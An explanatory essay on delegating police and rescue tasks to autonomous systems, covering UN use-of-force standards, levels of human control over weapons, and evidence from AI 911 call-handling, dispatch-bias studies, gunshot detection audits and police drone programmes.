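# Delegating policing and rescue tasks to autonomous systems without human oversight

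## The police duties at issue and what oversight means

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, senses, decides and acts without a person choosing each step. Police forces and rescue services could give such machines much of their work, such as answering an emergency call, searching a collapsed building, warning an armed man, or carrying a dressing to someone who is bleeding. Human oversight means a person has the information, time and authority to change or stop what the system does. Delegation without oversight means there is no such person while the machine works. Whether that could be safe or lawful depends on what the task requires. The requirements for police are unusually well documented because governments worked out international standards on the use of force in 1979 and 1990.

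Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) briefly argues that machines would fall short of those standards. Autonomous weapons systems are weapons, lethal or less lethal, that select and engage people or objects without further human action. The human rights organisation published the briefing in April 2015, the same month that states met to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on the weapons of war. Amnesty objected that the talks left out policing. The convention does not apply to riots or isolated acts of violence, but companies were already developing police robots that fire tear gas, plastic bullets and electric-shock darts. At that time, a person still controlled the firing.

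Police who have to use force must choose, from the means likely to work, the one with the lowest risk of injury. To do this, they need several kinds of equipment, some backup, and the ability to choose when and where to act so that they can limit the damage. Afterwards, they must get medical aid as quickly as possible to anyone injured or otherwise affected by their use of force, and they must notify relatives or close friends. Amnesty International called these "incredibly complex judgements" that require continuous training and a fresh assessment of situations that are never quite alike and keep changing. It concluded that an autonomous weapon system without meaningful human oversight would be very unlikely to manage them.

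In its briefing, Amnesty International called it "very unlikely" that machines could choose a moment, fetch a medic or tell a family. It offered no trial of any machine at these tasks, and predictions about what machines can do go out of date. Amnesty made stronger claims about other duties, holding that nobody could automate negotiation or the understanding of crowds, and that nobody should ever delegate life-and-death decisions. The nearest technical testimony in the briefing is an open letter of October 2013 from computer scientists, engineers and roboticists in 37 countries, but the quoted passage is about identifying targets, grasping a situation and using proportionate force, and doesn't mention first aid.

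The briefing compares robots with "highly trained and strictly accountable" officers, but many officers are often neither. *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* (Spagnolo, 2017) reports that some scholars of the law of war reject the assumption that humans fight more lawfully than machines would. Their argument is about combat and proves nothing about ambulance work, but a fair test would still compare machines and officers on the same duty. Amnesty International also argued that questions of ethics and legal accountability would remain even if engineers overcame every technical difficulty.

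### The standards behind the argument

The argument draws on two United Nations texts. Article 3 of the older one, the *Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials* (1979), allows officers to use force only when strictly necessary and only as far as their duty requires. The *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) is more detailed.

Principle 4 puts the steps in order. Officers try non-violent means first, and may turn to force only if those means fail or hold out no promise of working. Principle 5 applies once force has become unavoidable, and has four parts:

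- (a) officers exercise restraint and act in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to their legitimate aim;
- (b) they minimise damage and injury, and respect and preserve human life;
- (c) they ensure that any injured or affected person receives assistance and medical aid "at the earliest possible moment";
- (d) they ensure, with the same urgency, that someone notifies that person's relatives or close friends.

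Casey-Maslen (2016), in *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, distinguishes necessity from proportionality with the case of an unarmed, fleeing thief whom an officer can stop only by shooting. The shot is necessary for the arrest but disproportionate to the theft, so the officer has to let him go.

Under Principle 9, officers may use firearms against people only in self-defence or the defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to stop that person's escape. Even then, less extreme means must be insufficient. Officers may shoot with intent to kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. Principle 20 requires governments and police agencies to give special attention in training to ethics, human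 rights, crowd behaviour, and persuasion, negotiation and mediation. Amnesty International inferred from this passage that the skills are inherently human. The training requirement is good evidence of what the drafters thought police work involved, but it only weakly supports a conclusion about what a machine can or cannot learn to do.

Neither the Code nor the Basic Principles is a treaty. The General Assembly adopted the Code by resolution and sent it to governments, recommending that they consider it favourably. A UN crime congress in Havana adopted the Basic Principles, and the Assembly welcomed them later that year without a vote. The *Resource book on the use of force and firearms in law enforcement* (2017), from the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC) and its human rights office (OHCHR), describes both as "not legally binding".

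Part of their content still binds states through other sources of law. In 2006 a UN special rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the organisation, argued that the core provisions on force only apply rules that states had already accepted by treaty or custom. On that view, which UNODC and OHCHR cite, the substance of Article 3 and Principle 9 reflects binding law. Casey-Maslen argues more broadly that necessity, proportionality and precaution bind every state as general principles of law. He finds them expressed in Principle 4, in the proportionality clause of Principle 5 and in the clause on minimising injury. Precaution is the duty to plan and run an operation so that force is less likely and less harmful, and courts have since developed this duty in more detail. Akkuş (2022), in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*, is more cautious, arguing that the principles have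 no binding force of their own but that some of the key provisions on force have become "somewhat customary".

All of these arguments concern the decision to use force. They do not by themselves extend to the clauses on medical aid and notifying relatives, or to the rule on training, so it is safer to treat those as highly authoritative guidance. The duties in the 2015 argument therefore differ in their legal support. Neither the Code's Article 3 nor the Basic Principles contains an explicit rule about the time and place of using force, but the duty of precaution applies to that choice. Aid and notification have explicit clauses but weaker legal support, which a police force can make up for in its own rules. UNODC and OHCHR list care for the injured among the things that operating procedures may cover, and an officer who ignores such procedures may be guilty of neglect of duty.

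The two clauses require officers to *ensure* that an injured person receives aid and that relatives are notified. An officer who calls an ambulance and keeps the road open for it is doing what the clause asks, even though someone else treats the injury. On a plain reading, the clauses don't rule out using a machine to deliver aid, so long as a human official remains responsible for its arrival. It seems clear that the official is human, since the Basic Principles require officers to have suitable "moral, psychological and physical qualities", and Akkuş observes that the whole text presumes human agency. He also claims that a machine that decides to use lethal force would itself count as a law enforcement official, but this is hard to reconcile with the definition attached to the text, which covers officers of the law "whether appointed or elected".

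The duties to aid and to notify in Principle 5 arise only when police use force. They extend to any injured or affected person, so a bystander hit by a stray projectile has the same claim as the suspect. A walker with a broken leg at the foot of a cliff has no claim under Principle 5. Rescue services owe such people help under national law and their own service rules, whatever caused the injury. The 2015 argument therefore applies to rescue work by analogy. Its reasoning about judgement in changing conditions applies to a flood or a fire as well as to a police shooting, but most of the legal text does not apply to rescue work.

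### Why police are not soldiers

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons has been about war. In a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, explained why its conclusions do not carry over to policing. A state has a different relationship with the people under its protection than with its enemies in an armed conflict. Police have a duty to protect the public, including suspects. Officers must therefore weigh the circumstances of each case, including the person's intentions, before they use force. Heyns considered this duty much stronger in policing than in war. Reaching Critical Will reported that he also argued at talks on autonomous weapons that the obligation to protect the public is weaker in armed conflict.

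In *Suarez de Guerrero v. Colombia*, which Casey-Maslen recounts, police shot and killed a group of people whom they suspected of a kidnapping some days earlier, apparently without warning them or giving them a chance to surrender. The UN Human Rights Committee found in 1982 that the state had violated the right to life, because the officers could have tried to arrest them. Soldiers may in some circumstances attack people because of the group they belong to, but police may not do so on that basis alone, even when the group is suspected kidnappers. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls this requirement the "duty to individuate", which is hard for a machine that sorts people by type to meet.

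Heyns doubted that autonomous weapons could meet it, because such systems understood human intentions and the subtleties of behaviour so poorly. But he also objected to armed drones controlled by a person. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quotes him as telling a General Assembly committee that such machines "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using the minimum of force and assisting people who need help. A drone overhead cannot handcuff anyone or press on a wound, however good its operator's judgment, and he complained in his report that unmanned systems generally leave no room for capture. Another kind of machine might avoid this problem. He also wrote that turning unmanned weapons on striking mine workers could easily look like less than human treatment, even with less lethal weapons, an objection that better sensors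 would not resolve.

### Five levels of control

Amnesty International conceded in a footnote that "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Governments also use the phrase "in the loop", which is just as vague. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* notes that it could mean something as simple as pressing a button to start an attack. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) is more precise. It sets out five levels of human control over a weapon, drawn from research on how people supervise machinery. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, was writing for governments about war, but the levels fit police work just as well. An invented case will show how they differ.

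A man with a knife is standing among shoppers in a supermarket car park. A police drone carrying an electric-shock weapon is overhead, and an officer sits at its console some distance away.

At level 1, which is Sharkey's ideal, a person deliberates about the target before any attack begins. The officer can see the whole car park, hears from colleagues on the ground, and decides for herself whether the man threatens anyone at this moment. If he drops the knife, she can call off the shot. In this example, level 1 is also full remote control, because a person at a distance makes the decisions and the machine carries them out.

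At level 2 the program lists targets and a person chooses among them. For example, the drone's software marks three people who may be holding blades, one of whom has a rolled umbrella, and the officer decides which of them, if any, to act against. Sharkey could accept this if the officer has the time and quiet to think about each person. A ranked list would worry him, since people tend to choose the target at the top.

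At level 3 the software picks out one man, and the drone cannot fire until the officer approves. Sharkey rejects this safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by M.L. Cummings with an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who worked by approval became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. The experiment shows that requiring approval does not guarantee that an operator will think about the decision, though one experiment does not prove that approval fails for every task.

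At level 4, the software selects the man and gives the officer a limited time to veto the attack, for example eight seconds. If she is answering the radio and misses the deadline, the weapon fires. Sharkey objects that the officer has no time to consider doubts and that the attack goes ahead unless she stops it. He cites the American Patriot missile system as an example of what can happen when the time to veto is short. It shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. At level 5, the drone selects the man and fires without any human involvement.

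Some real machines are hard to place on the scale. Spagnolo uses a coarser one, with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of it, which corresponds roughly to levels 1 to 3, level 4 and level 5. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a man with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The robot was under remote control, so Spagnolo says that the example "does not prove much" about autonomy. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung developed for South Korea's border with the North, can issue a spoken warning and recognise raised hands as surrender. Some commentators believe that it could also decide to shoot by itself, which Samsung disputes. The scale measures who decides, not whether the decision is good, so people may still disagree about whether the Dallas killing was right even though humans had full control of the robot.

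The 2015 argument clearly covers level 5. How far it applies to levels 3 and 4, where a person is present but may not be doing much, depends on what "meaningful" means. Sharkey's partial definition is that the person in charge should know the full situation when the attack starts, be able to notice and react to any changes since the planning, take an active part, have enough time to deliberate, and have a quick way to stop the attack. The duties in question require an officer to keep reassessing the decision throughout the event as the facts change, so approving a plan once is not enough.

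These verdicts are about attacks, and some are weaker when the machine is bringing help. Suppose the man in the car park has collapsed, and software will send a drone with a defibrillator unless the officer vetoes it within the same eight seconds. An inattentive officer now lets aid through instead of a shock weapon. Automation bias remains, and a drone sent to the wrong patient is unavailable to another, but Sharkey's complaint about harm by default is much weaker. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who adopt his five levels with small changes, propose rules that tie the required level to the mission, the place and how the system does its task. Their rules are for weapons, but the same approach suits the rest of police and rescue work, where a single level would be too strict for some tasks and too lax for others.

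### The questions for each duty

The 2015 argument mixes several reasons for doubt that each need a different kind of evidence. Three questions separate these reasons, and all three apply to every duty from the emergency call to the report afterwards.

Trials can settle whether a machine can do the sensing and physical work that a police duty requires. It may be able to do one part of a duty but not another. For example, a drone may find an injured man but have no means of turning him on his side.

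*Can it judge well when conditions change?* If a search drone finds nine dummies out of ten in a dry field (again an illustrative figure), that is weak evidence of how well it would find frightened people moving about in a foggy wood. The answer depends on how the machine performs at the edge of its operating conditions, meaning the range of places, weather, people and events for which its makers built and tested it, and on whether it detects that it has left them.

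The law, including the laws on automated decisions, and the people whom the decision affects must determine whether a person has to do a task that a machine could do. No trial can answer this question. For example, an automatic system can phone a widow and read out the news of her husband's death without a mistake, but she may still be entitled to hear it from a person.

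## Answering emergency calls and sending the first response

A call-taker answers an emergency call, works out what has happened and gives the call a priority, and a dispatcher then sends police, firefighters or an ambulance. In some American cities a drone often reaches the scene first, and the police may send fewer officers or none after seeing its video. Alarms such as gunshot sensors start the same process without a caller. None of these steps involves force, but officers arrive in a different frame of mind if they expect a gunman rather than a man holding a phone, so the duty of precaution arguably begins with the call.

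### Taking the call

In the United States, automated call-takers have so far been used mainly on the non-emergency lines that many centres run alongside 911, the emergency number. In Lake County, Indiana, a voice assistant called AVA answered more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. The centre adopted AVA because it could not find enough staff. Aurelian, which makes AVA, serves more than 60 agencies, and its chief executive says AVA has handled as many as 300 calls at once in training. An employee checks AVA's work, but CBS News gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many callers got the right help.

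Someone in danger may call the wrong number. Police1's *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity*, an article sponsored by the maker of a similar product, describes an assistant that talks to callers in English or Spanish and transfers the call to a person if it identifies an emergency. The software therefore makes the first and most important decision, whether the call is an emergency, by itself. The article recalls a 1995 case in Lowell, Massachusetts, in which a young girl whispered into the phone while a gunman was still in her home. A stand-in call-taker missed the word "shooting" and sent officers to a report of an injured child. They found her wounded and her three siblings dead. The city's former police superintendent thinks AI could have changed the outcome. It might have, but one human failure isn't evidence that a machine would have done better, and speech recognition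 is also less reliable when a caller is frightened, whispering, and speaking a second language.

Other centres are moving more slowly. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Milwaukee's centre uses AI to train its operators and grade recordings of their calls. Its director told reporters in January 2026 that "we're not automating emergency call handling", and also hinted at tools for live calls later in the year. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that a regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts announced in August that it would phase in AI for non-emergency calls.

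A person can also handle every message and still lack the information that oversight requires. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a 911 centre in Ohio that accepts text messages in 55 languages and translates them by machine. Two of the visitors who tried the service wrote in Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble. The system expected Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in texts, and Nepali in the Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. A dispatcher reads the translation and replies, but usually doesn't know the original language, so a fluent mistranslation would look like a correct one. The sender might spot the mistake, but the service doesn't show senders the translation or disclose that a machine produced it.

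This test was small, informal and unscored, so it shows ways the software can fail but not how often it does. The centre's staff couldn't say how often either, because the vendor had given them no evaluation data. The city already provides human interpreters for voice calls and used them about 4,000 times in 2024. A fair trial would compare the software with those interpreters, whereas defenders of such tools tend to compare them with no translation at all.

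### Recognising a cardiac arrest

The evidence is much better for one narrow kind of classification, recognising from a call that someone's heart has stopped. A dispatcher who recognises this can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance comes. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of these cases during the first call, according to the 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

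In Copenhagen, software monitors calls to the emergency medical service and estimates every second how likely the patient is to be in cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a randomised trial to test whether its alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. Between September 2018 and December 2019, whenever the software detected a likely arrest, the system randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore the alerts. The researchers then checked the calls against the national cardiac arrest register and analysed 654 confirmed cases.

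The alerts made no clear difference. Dispatchers who saw them recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%), and those who did not recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), a gap that could easily be due to chance (P = .15). Both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, although the software detected them after about 1.4 minutes.

Working alone, the software recognised 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests among the 169,049 calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. These figures are not comparable with the 90.5% from the trial, because the trial included only arrests that the software had already flagged, which were presumably easier for people to recognise too. Dispatchers in the trial's two groups still missed a total of 54 arrests that the software had caught.

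The trial did not establish why dispatchers who saw the alerts made so little use of them, which is the reverse of automation bias. One possible reason is that the tool gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Another is that only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own judgements that a caller was describing a cardiac arrest. A nurse who has seen more than four false alerts for every true one has some reason to trust her own judgement instead.

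Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every software alert in the trial would have meant recognising the 54 missed cardiac arrests but sending 1,519 additional full emergency responses, a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent out with lights and sirens. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, which seems reasonable when ambulances are free but less so when all of them are busy. Recognising an arrest also does not guarantee that the patient will survive, and nobody in the trial let the software dispatch ambulances on its own. It could not have replaced the dispatchers, because downtime meant it processed only three-quarters of incoming calls.

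### Setting the priority

Doctors can later confirm whether a patient had a cardiac arrest, but the right priority for a police call is less clear-cut. When a caller reports a stranger standing near a monument, someone must decide whether to send officers now, later or not at all. People still make this decision in most places, but staff are scarce. In a survey of 774 American centres, one in four dispatch posts was vacant between 2019 and 2022. The EU's AI Act classifies software that sets dispatch priorities as high-risk.

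In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite that survey as one reason why centres may adopt AI before anyone has tested it properly. They gave invented call transcripts to 11 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked each model to assign a priority on a five-level scale that real dispatchers use. The lowest level means that no officer needs to attend. Each call came in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the suspect wore Islamic dress, whether the person concerned was a man or a woman, or whether the caller described the suspect as Black. A model that based its answer only on the incident would give both versions the same priority.

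When violence was in progress, as in stabbings, fights and hostage situations, the detail shifted the priority by an average of only 0.015 of a level. In the other scenarios, where the facts left room for doubt, the average shift was 0.207. Whether the detail would raise or lower the priority was hard to predict. A sign that the man was Muslim raised the priority of an abandoned bag in a subway station by 0.385 of a level in English, averaged over all the models. In the monument scenario, the same kind of sign lowered the priority, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by more than a level and a half. When a caller said that the man following her home was Black, the models tended to treat the call as less urgent. Anyone checking only for the familiar stereotype would miss the errors that lowered the priority.

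Human call-takers also do worse when the facts are unclear. Guey and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 police calls in which dispatchers classified 93% of in-progress incidents correctly, but only 83% of the others. An unsure call-taker can ask another question, but the models had to answer in one word from a fixed transcript, so the experiment tested their first impression and left out much of a call-taker's skill. The experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy, since an ambiguous call may not have a single right priority.

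In an earlier experiment, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) showed three models stills from 928 real home-security videos and asked, separately, whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. In videos where human annotators saw no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police 11.9% of the time, Gemini 1.0 did so 38.5% of the time, and Claude 3 Sonnet 43.0%. The GPT-4 figure excludes the four-fifths of its responses that were refusals. Gemini never stated outright that a crime was happening in any video, although the annotators had found one in about 39% of them. In one exchange, reprinted in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-4 concluded that a visitor was simply reading some papers by the door, but still recommended calling the police when asked the second question.

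These results come from models from 2023 and 2024, which are now outdated and saw at most ten silent frames of each video. Jain and colleagues also did not ask people the same questions. Guey and colleagues tested newer models, but on text, so their study doesn't show how a current model would judge the videos. It does suggest that the underlying difficulty has lasted, because in both experiments the models had the most trouble when the facts did not determine whether police were needed.

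### Gunshot alarms

ShotSpotter, probably the most familiar automatic alarm in American policing, uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire, so no one has to call the police. Its maker, SoundThinking (2026), counted 200,876 published alerts in 2025. When the sensors pick up a bang, software classifies it, and an employee at the company's review centre, rather than a police officer, then has about a minute to confirm or change the result. Most detections are not passed on. The police receive an alert only if the employee decides that the sound was gunfire. In New York, the police department's computer system then opens an incident and routes it to the local precinct and to officers' phones.

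The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that officers responding to alerts confirmed between 8% and 20% of them as shootings in the sampled months. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), classed 47 as unfounded (5%), and could not tell whether the remaining 771 (82%) were shootings. They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

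The police department objects that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false. People who fire guns tend to leave, and evidence may emerge after the first officers have gone, although the department does not track how often that happens. If the classifications made at the scene were right, gunfire caused between 13% and 95% of those 940 alerts. That range is too wide to show whether the system works well, which is a serious criticism after nine years and more than $45 million.

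The city's contract scored ShotSpotter by dividing published alerts by the sum of published alerts, missed shootings and shootings wrongly dismissed. False alarms counted as published alerts, so they raised the score. In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter published 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2, which gave it 84% against a target of 90%. Another 100 false alerts that month would have raised its score to 91%.

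Speed is the best argument for the sensors. The auditors found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts in an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about shots fired outdoors. That 98-second difference could matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding, but it is much less than the five minutes public figures had claimed. Arriving sooner also helps only when there is someone at the scene for officers to find.

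Other cities have produced similarly low figures. In Chicago, the Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of 50,176 alerts (9.1%), or 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, but this assumes that the alerts are accurate, which is the point in dispute. Chicago later stopped using ShotSpotter, and in August 2026 it was revising a plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

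*Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) reports that Detroit police recovered a firearm after 798 of 5,853 ShotSpotter alerts and made an arrest after only two. The study is still under peer review, and its alerts start in 2018, two years before the council approved the system, a discrepancy that needs explaining. The city's police chief credits ShotSpotter with many more arrests in 2025, but press reports quote him giving two different figures, 78 and 256.

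### Why rare events produce false alarms

Some of these disappointing percentages would arise even with very good sensors. Suppose that a camera system screens a million objects for guns and that exactly one of them is a gun. It detects 99% of guns and raises one false alarm for every 100,000 harmless objects. These numbers are illustrative, and flattering to the machine. The expected number of true alarms is 1 × 0.99, or about one. The expected number of false alarms is 999,999 ÷ 100,000, or about ten. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

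0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%.

Even if the system caught every gun, the chance that an alarm was for a real gun would still be only about 9%, because most alarms come from harmless objects. Cutting false alarms to one per million harmless objects would raise that chance to about half, as would using the same system in a place with ten guns per million objects. A police force that buys a detector because of its "99% accuracy" therefore still doesn't know how often officers responding to an alarm will find a gun.

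The same arithmetic explains the Copenhagen figures. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than trained nurses and paramedics did, but more than four in five of its alerts were false. It correctly passed over 97.4% of the calls that were not about a cardiac arrest. However, cardiac arrests made up only 0.7% of all calls, so the 2.6% of other calls that it wrongly flagged came to roughly 4,400 false alerts, against about 940 true ones.

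The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Sending an ambulance unnecessarily wastes time and may delay one for someone else, while sending armed police can endanger the person wrongly identified as a threat, as happened after a mistaken gun alert at a Baltimore County school. A human reviewer can catch errors before the police set off, but only with better information than the sensor provided, so listening again to the same recording may not be enough.

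### Drones as first responders

A drone as first responder programme gets better information about an emergency call by launching a camera drone from a fixed dock, often on a roof, to look at the scene. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD’s Drone as First Responder program* describes a typical success. A caller reports an angry man waving a gun in the street. Through the drone's camera, the pilot sees that he is holding a phone, so the officers on their way turn off their sirens and slow down. This precaution means they arrive calmer and with less reason to draw their weapons.

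Most of the available figures come from the departments themselves. Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* reports the figures for Cincinnati, Orlando and Jefferson Parish from a conference session sponsored by Skydio, a drone maker. Fernández's *Called 911?*, written for The Independent, cites police claims for the Chula Vista and St. Louis figures.

| Programme | Scale | Reported speed or effect | Source |
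|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, Texas | 8 docks; 2,083 flights since 20 May 2026, about 27 a day | In one search of a parking garage, 2 patrol cars instead of 15 | Police1 |
| Cincinnati, Ohio | 25 drones covering about 90% of the city | Police called off a field officer 21% of the time | Police1 |
| Orlando, Florida | 11 drones | Arrival in 2 to 5 minutes; ahead of officers 77% of the time | Police1 |
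| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | 26 drones; about 17,000 flights | First on scene 83% of the time | Police1 |
| Chula Vista, California | More than 25,000 flights since 2018 | Arrival in 97 seconds on average; about one call in five resolved without a patrol | Fernández |
| St. Louis, Missouri | 2 drones | Arrival possible within 70 seconds of dispatch | Fernández |

Departments choose which calls to send drones to and place their docks where calls are frequent, so none of these percentages applies to emergency calls in general. A randomised trial led by the criminologist Scott Mourtgos, with police in Montgomery County, Maryland, and in Philadelphia, is more informative. Fernández reports that drones helped most with second-priority calls, such as a shop theft in progress, where they arrived about two minutes sooner than the usual response. The researchers cautioned that they could not determine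 from their data whether the faster response justified the expense and the loss of privacy.

New York police delegate the piloting of drones but not the decision to send them. They deploy the drones remotely from station houses, and the aircraft then fly autonomously to selected priority calls, including ShotSpotter alerts and robberies. In Dallas, experienced officers watch incoming calls and dispatchers' notes and choose where to send drones. They fly to nearly every vehicle collision within two miles of a dock and use experience and intuition to pick the other calls. The programme's director, Sergeant Yancy Graves, says that his pilots "don't make decisions" and only give information. He means that they don't direct the officers on the ground, but they do decide which calls get a drone.

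Orlando has automated slightly more of the decision to launch a drone. Its software picks out keywords such as "gunfire" or "burglary" while the caller is still talking, and staff then decide whether to launch. By contrast, Chesterfield County in Virginia requires a human pilot at all times and bans weapons on its drones, according to WVTF's *Chesterfield County Police say new Drone First Responders won't be armed*.

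In 2025 the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office announced a trial of a self-driving patrol car. Such a car automates the driving, but somebody still has to decide which streets it patrols and what counts as a reason to stop.

A machine could probably take some launch decisions without much loss. "Fly to every collision within two miles" is already close to a rule, and an unnecessary flight does little harm beyond using battery charge and intruding on the privacy of the people underneath. The results from Guey and colleagues give more reason for caution about a vague report of a suspicious stranger, because the stranger's apparent religion could influence whether the police film him. Automatic launching would also remove a check on other automatic systems. By May 2026 SoundThinking (2026) had live integrations with drone programmes in 16 cities. If a gunshot alert launched a drone with no further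 approval, the company's own reviewer would be the last person to check the alert. Automatic flight also lets one person supervise several drones, which leaves less attention for each.

### Calling officers off

Cancelling a response is riskier than launching a drone. Officers can ignore the footage if a drone flies to a harmless scene, but a person in trouble may get no help if someone calls off the officers because the scene looks harmless.

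Cincinnati's police regard the 21% saving in responses as the biggest benefit of their programme. Many of the cancellations sound sensible, such as when the cars from a reported collision have driven away or someone has already cleared an obstruction from the road. A drone's camera can confirm both. But operators also use drones for a first look at silent 911 calls and reports of unknown trouble, where an empty street is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the caller may be indoors and unable to speak. Neither Police1 nor Fernández reports how often a cancelled call turned out to be a real emergency. Without that number, it is unclear whether the saving came mostly from avoiding unnecessary trips or included some serious misses.

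Orlando handles reports of gunfire more carefully. If a single caller reports possible shots and the drone's camera shows nothing, the department can send fewer officers less urgently, but it still sends someone to check. A machine could make this adjustment with fairly little risk, because a wrong guess would delay help but not withhold it. Cancelling the response entirely, however, requires judging what the camera could not show, and in these American programmes people still make that judgement.

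## Choosing the time and place of police action

When and where police choose to make an arrest largely determines who could get hurt, even before anyone has decided whether to use force. Police who have found a man wanted for armed robbery might be able to arrest him at a street market on Saturday morning, at home with his two children later that day, or on an empty road that evening. At the market, a stray shot could hit a shopper. At home, the children are in the way, and he knows the rooms better than the officers do. On the road nobody else is near, but he could drive his car at an officer.

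Amnesty International listed choosing the time and place of police action among the duties that a machine without oversight would be unlikely to manage. It quoted Heyns, who wrote that decisions about human life often require "anticipation of the direction in which events are unfolding". He was writing about war, but Amnesty thought the point applied even more to policing. Trained people also fail to anticipate events, as in the best-known legal case on the subject.

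### The Gibraltar shootings

The case is *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995. By early 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, was planning an attack in Gibraltar, a British territory at the southern tip of Spain. They expected a car bomb on Tuesday 8 March, at the spot where soldiers assembled for the weekly changing of the guard. They had the names and photographs of three suspects, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage. The police commissioner's orders were to protect life, foil the attack and arrest the suspects with minimum force. Soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces regiment, came to help with the arrests.

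The first chance to act was at the border. A Gibraltar detective watched from the Spanish immigration post on Sunday 6 March, but the Spanish officers apparently showed him passports only from cars carrying two men and a woman. Savage drove in alone, and the other two suspects came later on foot. On the Gibraltar side, commanders did not tell the ordinary customs and police officers about the operation. They feared alerting the suspects, so they did not slow the line of cars or check every passport.

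The British government later argued that it might not have had enough evidence to hold the three at the border, and that if released, they could have tried again, knowing that the police suspected them. The Court replied that the danger to the people of Gibraltar outweighed the risk of a failed prosecution.

The second problem was the briefing, held at midnight before the suspects arrived. An intelligence officer testified that a timer was considered highly unlikely and a remote control far more likely, because a recent IRA bomb on a timer had killed many civilians in Enniskillen. The police commissioner and his deputy left the briefing expecting either device. The soldiers took the likelier device as a certainty and expected a "button job", a bomb that a suspect could set off by pressing a button.

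The briefers had also considered a "blocking car", an empty vehicle parked to keep a space for the one with the bomb. They thought this unlikely, partly because it would take two trips and partly because they expected parking spaces to be available. But a local chief inspector who wasn't at the briefing said he would not have brought a bomb in on the Tuesday because it would be hard to park, which is the problem a blocking car solves.

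The soldiers also heard that the suspects would almost certainly be armed and would probably detonate the bomb if cornered. When asked at the inquest how this fitted with the IRA's wish to spare civilians, their senior officer answered that the suspects would still want some propaganda success. By that reasoning, evidence of that wish could not count against the assumption that the suspects would detonate the bomb.

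Savage parked a Renault in the assembly area. A bomb-disposal adviser looked at it briefly from the outside and reported a suspected car bomb. The police handed control to the soldiers, who shot all three suspects dead in the street. None of the three had a gun or a detonator, and the Renault contained no bomb. Police later found explosives and timers in another car in Marbella, Spain. The briefing had played down the possibilities of a blocking car and a timer, but both were apparently true.

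The European Court of Human Rights found no plot to kill the suspects and accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but it faulted the control and organisation of the operation. *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* (Tan, 1995) summarises the ground as insufficient allowance for errors in the intelligence, combined with the soldiers' training to use lethal force. The vote was ten to nine. The dissenters found no violation of the right to life and warned against the benefit of hindsight (Ryssdal, Bernhardt and colleagues, 1995, *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*). Their warning is fair to planners who could not have known that the car was empty, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the briefing, because the people in the room had already thought of both alternatives and could have told the soldiers that these remained open.

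### The duty of precaution

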